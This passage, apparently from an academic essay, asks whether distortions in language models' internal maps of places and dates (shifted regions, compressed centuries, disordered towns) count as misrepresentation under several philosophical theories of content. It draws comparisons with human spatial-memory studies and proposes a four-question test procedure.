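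The best argument for treating the world as the map's target is that an accurate map of the Earth would help a model predict many kinds of text, including descriptions of distances, flight times, weather and time zones. Williams accepts that a model trained only on text could represent real geography as a step towards its predictions. For example, to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, the model might start from the true capitals and then adjust its answer.

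Training on human ratings strengthens this case. Raters prefer some answers because they are true or helpful, so this training selects against a falsehood because it is false. Most published maps come from models without this training, while Li and colleagues found compressed time in models further trained to follow instructions. The world is therefore a more plausible target for the compressed timeline than for the maps. Still, raters probably never checked how a model compares 1615 with 1625, so the further training may not have changed the timeline's spacing.

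Whether a map copied from skewed reports is wrong depends on what it is used to represent. In the seventeenth century, many European mapmakers drew California as an island because they copied earlier accounts. Their maps were wrong, even if they were copied faithfully, because people used them as maps of America. A historian could print the same outline to show what people believed at the time, and it would be correct. A common reply to the case for text is that such a map is still wrong about the land. That is true if the target is the world, but the reply doesn't establish that it is.

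The comparison with California is also imperfect, because the mapmakers copied accounts that contained a false claim, whereas text that rarely mentions Fiji may contain no false statements about where Fiji is. If a model misplaces Fiji because the word counts are unreliable, its map may match those counts but contradict what writers state. "The text" as a target could therefore mean either the statistics of words or the claims that writers make. If the target is the claims, misplacing Fiji is an error, even if the map does not represent the Earth itself.

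*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) is more sceptical that models have targets of their own. A representation always loses information, and the paper argues that nothing in the system determines which losses are correct and that only people can. Williams can answer that training favours some losses over others, which gives a standard of success without anyone judging the map. The disagreement is smaller for chat models, because people's judgements are part of their training.

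Williams also proposes separating the two targets by adjusting the activations so that their arrangement matches either the world or the word statistics more closely, then seeing which change helps the model more. This requires cases where the two differ, such as Australia, which probably appears more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. For geography, one edit could move Dakar to its true distance from Paris, and another could move it to the shorter distance implied by word counts. The better edit is the one that makes a basic model assign a higher probability to real text, or makes a model trained on human ratings give more true answers.

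### Distortions in people's mental maps

People's knowledge of geography is distorted too. Stevens and Coupe (1978), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations*, asked people for the direction from San Diego to Reno. Most thought Reno was to the north-east, but it is about 17 degrees west of due north. Stevens and Coupe proposed that people remember which state each city is in and that Nevada is east of California, then work out the direction from those facts.

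Tversky (1981) found in *Distortions in Memory for Maps* that people remember separate regions as more neatly lined up than they are. Shown the correct map and one with South America moved west, more directly below North America, most participants preferred the altered map. Most also thought that Philadelphia was north of Rome, although it is about two degrees farther south.

The error about Reno is especially relevant to language models because a probe that had only state labels would also put Reno east of San Diego. The centre of Nevada is about 2.5 degrees of longitude east of the centre of California. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that models locate places through reference points at several scales, which resembles Stevens and Coupe's explanation. Pairs like Reno and San Diego would test their suggestion, since the east-west order of the cities is the reverse of the order of their states.

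Psychologists still dispute whether people have mental maps. Moar and Bower (1983), in *Inconsistency in Spatial Knowledge*, asked people to estimate the angles between streets that formed a triangle. The three estimates added up to more than 180 degrees, which is impossible on a flat map. Warren and colleagues (2017), in *Wormholes in virtual space*, had people explore a virtual maze with hidden passages that moved and turned them in physically impossible ways. The shortcuts people took afterwards fitted no flat map. Warren and colleagues propose that people have a labelled graph, a network of places joined by paths, with a rough distance and direction attached to each path that don't all have to fit together. Peer and colleagues (2021), in *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs*, argue that people use both maps and graphs.

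If a language model has a graph of places labelled with distances, a probe for latitude and longitude will fit the graph to a single map and create distortions wherever its parts don't fit together. Each distance in the graph could be accurate or inaccurate, so a researcher would have to judge them one by one. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed impossible streets from their networks' taxi routes, which is a reason to take seriously the possibility that a model has such a graph.

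The human studies also show that people can make systematic errors about geography and still know it, so a distortion doesn't by itself count against a model having a map. But these studies don't settle what a model's map is supposed to represent. People use what they know to travel and find out when they are wrong, so nobody doubts that their judgements about Reno are about the real city, but a model trained only on text isn't corrected in this way.

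### One procedure for three cases

A researcher can apply these conditions to any distortion by asking four questions in order:

1. Does the distortion survive the checks for errors made by the measurement?
2. Do the model's answers depend on how the places or dates are arranged?
3. Does the distortion remain when one reads the arrangement by the model's own rule?
4. Does what remains differ from the model's target?

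The distortion is misrepresentation only if the answer to all four questions is yes. Cummins would object to the third, since he thinks content doesn't depend on use.

#### A shifted region

Suppose a recovered map puts New Zealand's towns 600 km too far west. If the researcher fitted the probe without any places in Oceania, they can stop at the first question, because the missing examples are enough to explain the error.

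If the shift also appears with ordinary training data and persists through the other checks, asking the model for the distance from Auckland to Sydney can help show whether it uses the shifted position. The true distance is about 2,160 km. A model that relies on the shifted position, and reads it as the probe does, should give about 1,560 km. If it gives the true distance, the later layers either correct the shift or get the distance from somewhere else.

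Suppose the model gives the shorter distance. For Cummins, this is an error if the function of the activations is to supply New Zealand's location. It is also what he calls an unforced error, because the same arrangement could hold the correct position. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's theory also requires that moving New Zealand to its true position improves the model's answers. On Williams's account, if the model learned only from text, the move must improve its predictions, and must improve them more than moving New Zealand towards the position that word counts suggest.

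We can't yet reach a verdict under any of the three theories, because the published probe studies don't report how far each country is displaced on average. Assuming the world is the target, this would be a clear case of misrepresentation if the model's distance errors matched the displacement and disappeared when a researcher corrected New Zealand's position.

#### Compressed centuries

The first question is still partly open for compressed time, because the change from years beginning with 1 to years beginning with 2 could explain some of the evidence. Rating 1615 and 1625 as very similar also isn't false, since "similar" has no fixed standard. But suppose the model does have a compressed timeline.

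The case then depends on the third question. Models give correct dates for many events, including the birth and death years of people whom El-Shangiti and colleagues' probes misplaced. If those dates come from the squeezed timeline, the later layers must be correcting for its uneven spacing. The timeline would then be an adequate map of the past on Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's theory, because they expect useful maps to be simplified and even distorted, partly because a complete copy would take too many resources to use. On Williams's account, the timeline would also contain no error about dates if its target is the past, and if its target is text, the spacing may be right as well.

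Cummins's theory could lead to a different conclusion. If the spacing is part of the timeline's content, the timeline represents antiquity as shorter than it was, and is inaccurate even if the model never gives a wrong date. But not every feature of a representation has to mean something. *More about Error* uses the example of the Fahrenheit scale, which represents differences in temperature but not ratios, so 80 degrees isn't twice as hot as 40. Similarly, if the timeline represents only the order of events, its spacing can't make it inaccurate.

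The conclusion would change if the model consistently underestimated intervals in the distant past. A researcher could name pairs of events without their dates and ask the model how many years separated them. If the answers were too short for seventeenth-century pairs but right for recent ones, the later layers would probably be treating the squeezed scale as even. This would be misrepresentation under all three theories, if the target is the past and the model uses the timeline to answer. It would still be misrepresentation on Li and colleagues' view that a model constructs its own version of time, because a constructed version can still be inaccurate about its target.

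#### Disorder within a country

Llama-2-7B's recovered map puts most towns in roughly the right part of the world but orders them poorly within their countries. If the model has only country labels, the answer to the second question is no. On Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's theory, the labels would be detectors, and there would be no map of a country's interior that could be wrong. With only a label for France, for example, the model could not misrepresent the latitude of Limoges.

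On Cummins's theory, even this can be an error. If the model needs a town's position and has only a label for the country, every representation available to it is inadequate. He calls this a forced error. His examples include trying to colour every map with three colours, when some maps need a fourth to keep neighbouring territories distinct.

The errors within countries are probably not all forced, since Barenholtz found more order among a country's towns after he removed the country information. The model therefore has some means of representing where the towns are, though later layers may not be able to use it. *More about Error* gives a historical parallel. Galileo represented the distance a moving body travels as an area on a diagram. When the acceleration wasn't uniform, the area had a curved edge, and the geometry of his day had no method for comparing it with other areas.

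On Williams's account, disorder among the towns is an error only if training gave the activations the task of ordering them. Predicting text rarely depends on whether Limoges is north or south of Lyon. If the order never affected the model's success, the activations have no target at that level of detail. The case for a target is stronger if further training rewarded the model for correct directions.

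A researcher could test whether the disorder in the map represents anything by repeating the measurement with different prompts and different places for training the probe. If Limoges lands in a different part of France each time, its position is noise. But suppose it always appears 200 km too far north, and the model's answers also put it north of towns that are really to its north. If correcting its internal position then corrects those answers, the model was misrepresenting where Limoges is.
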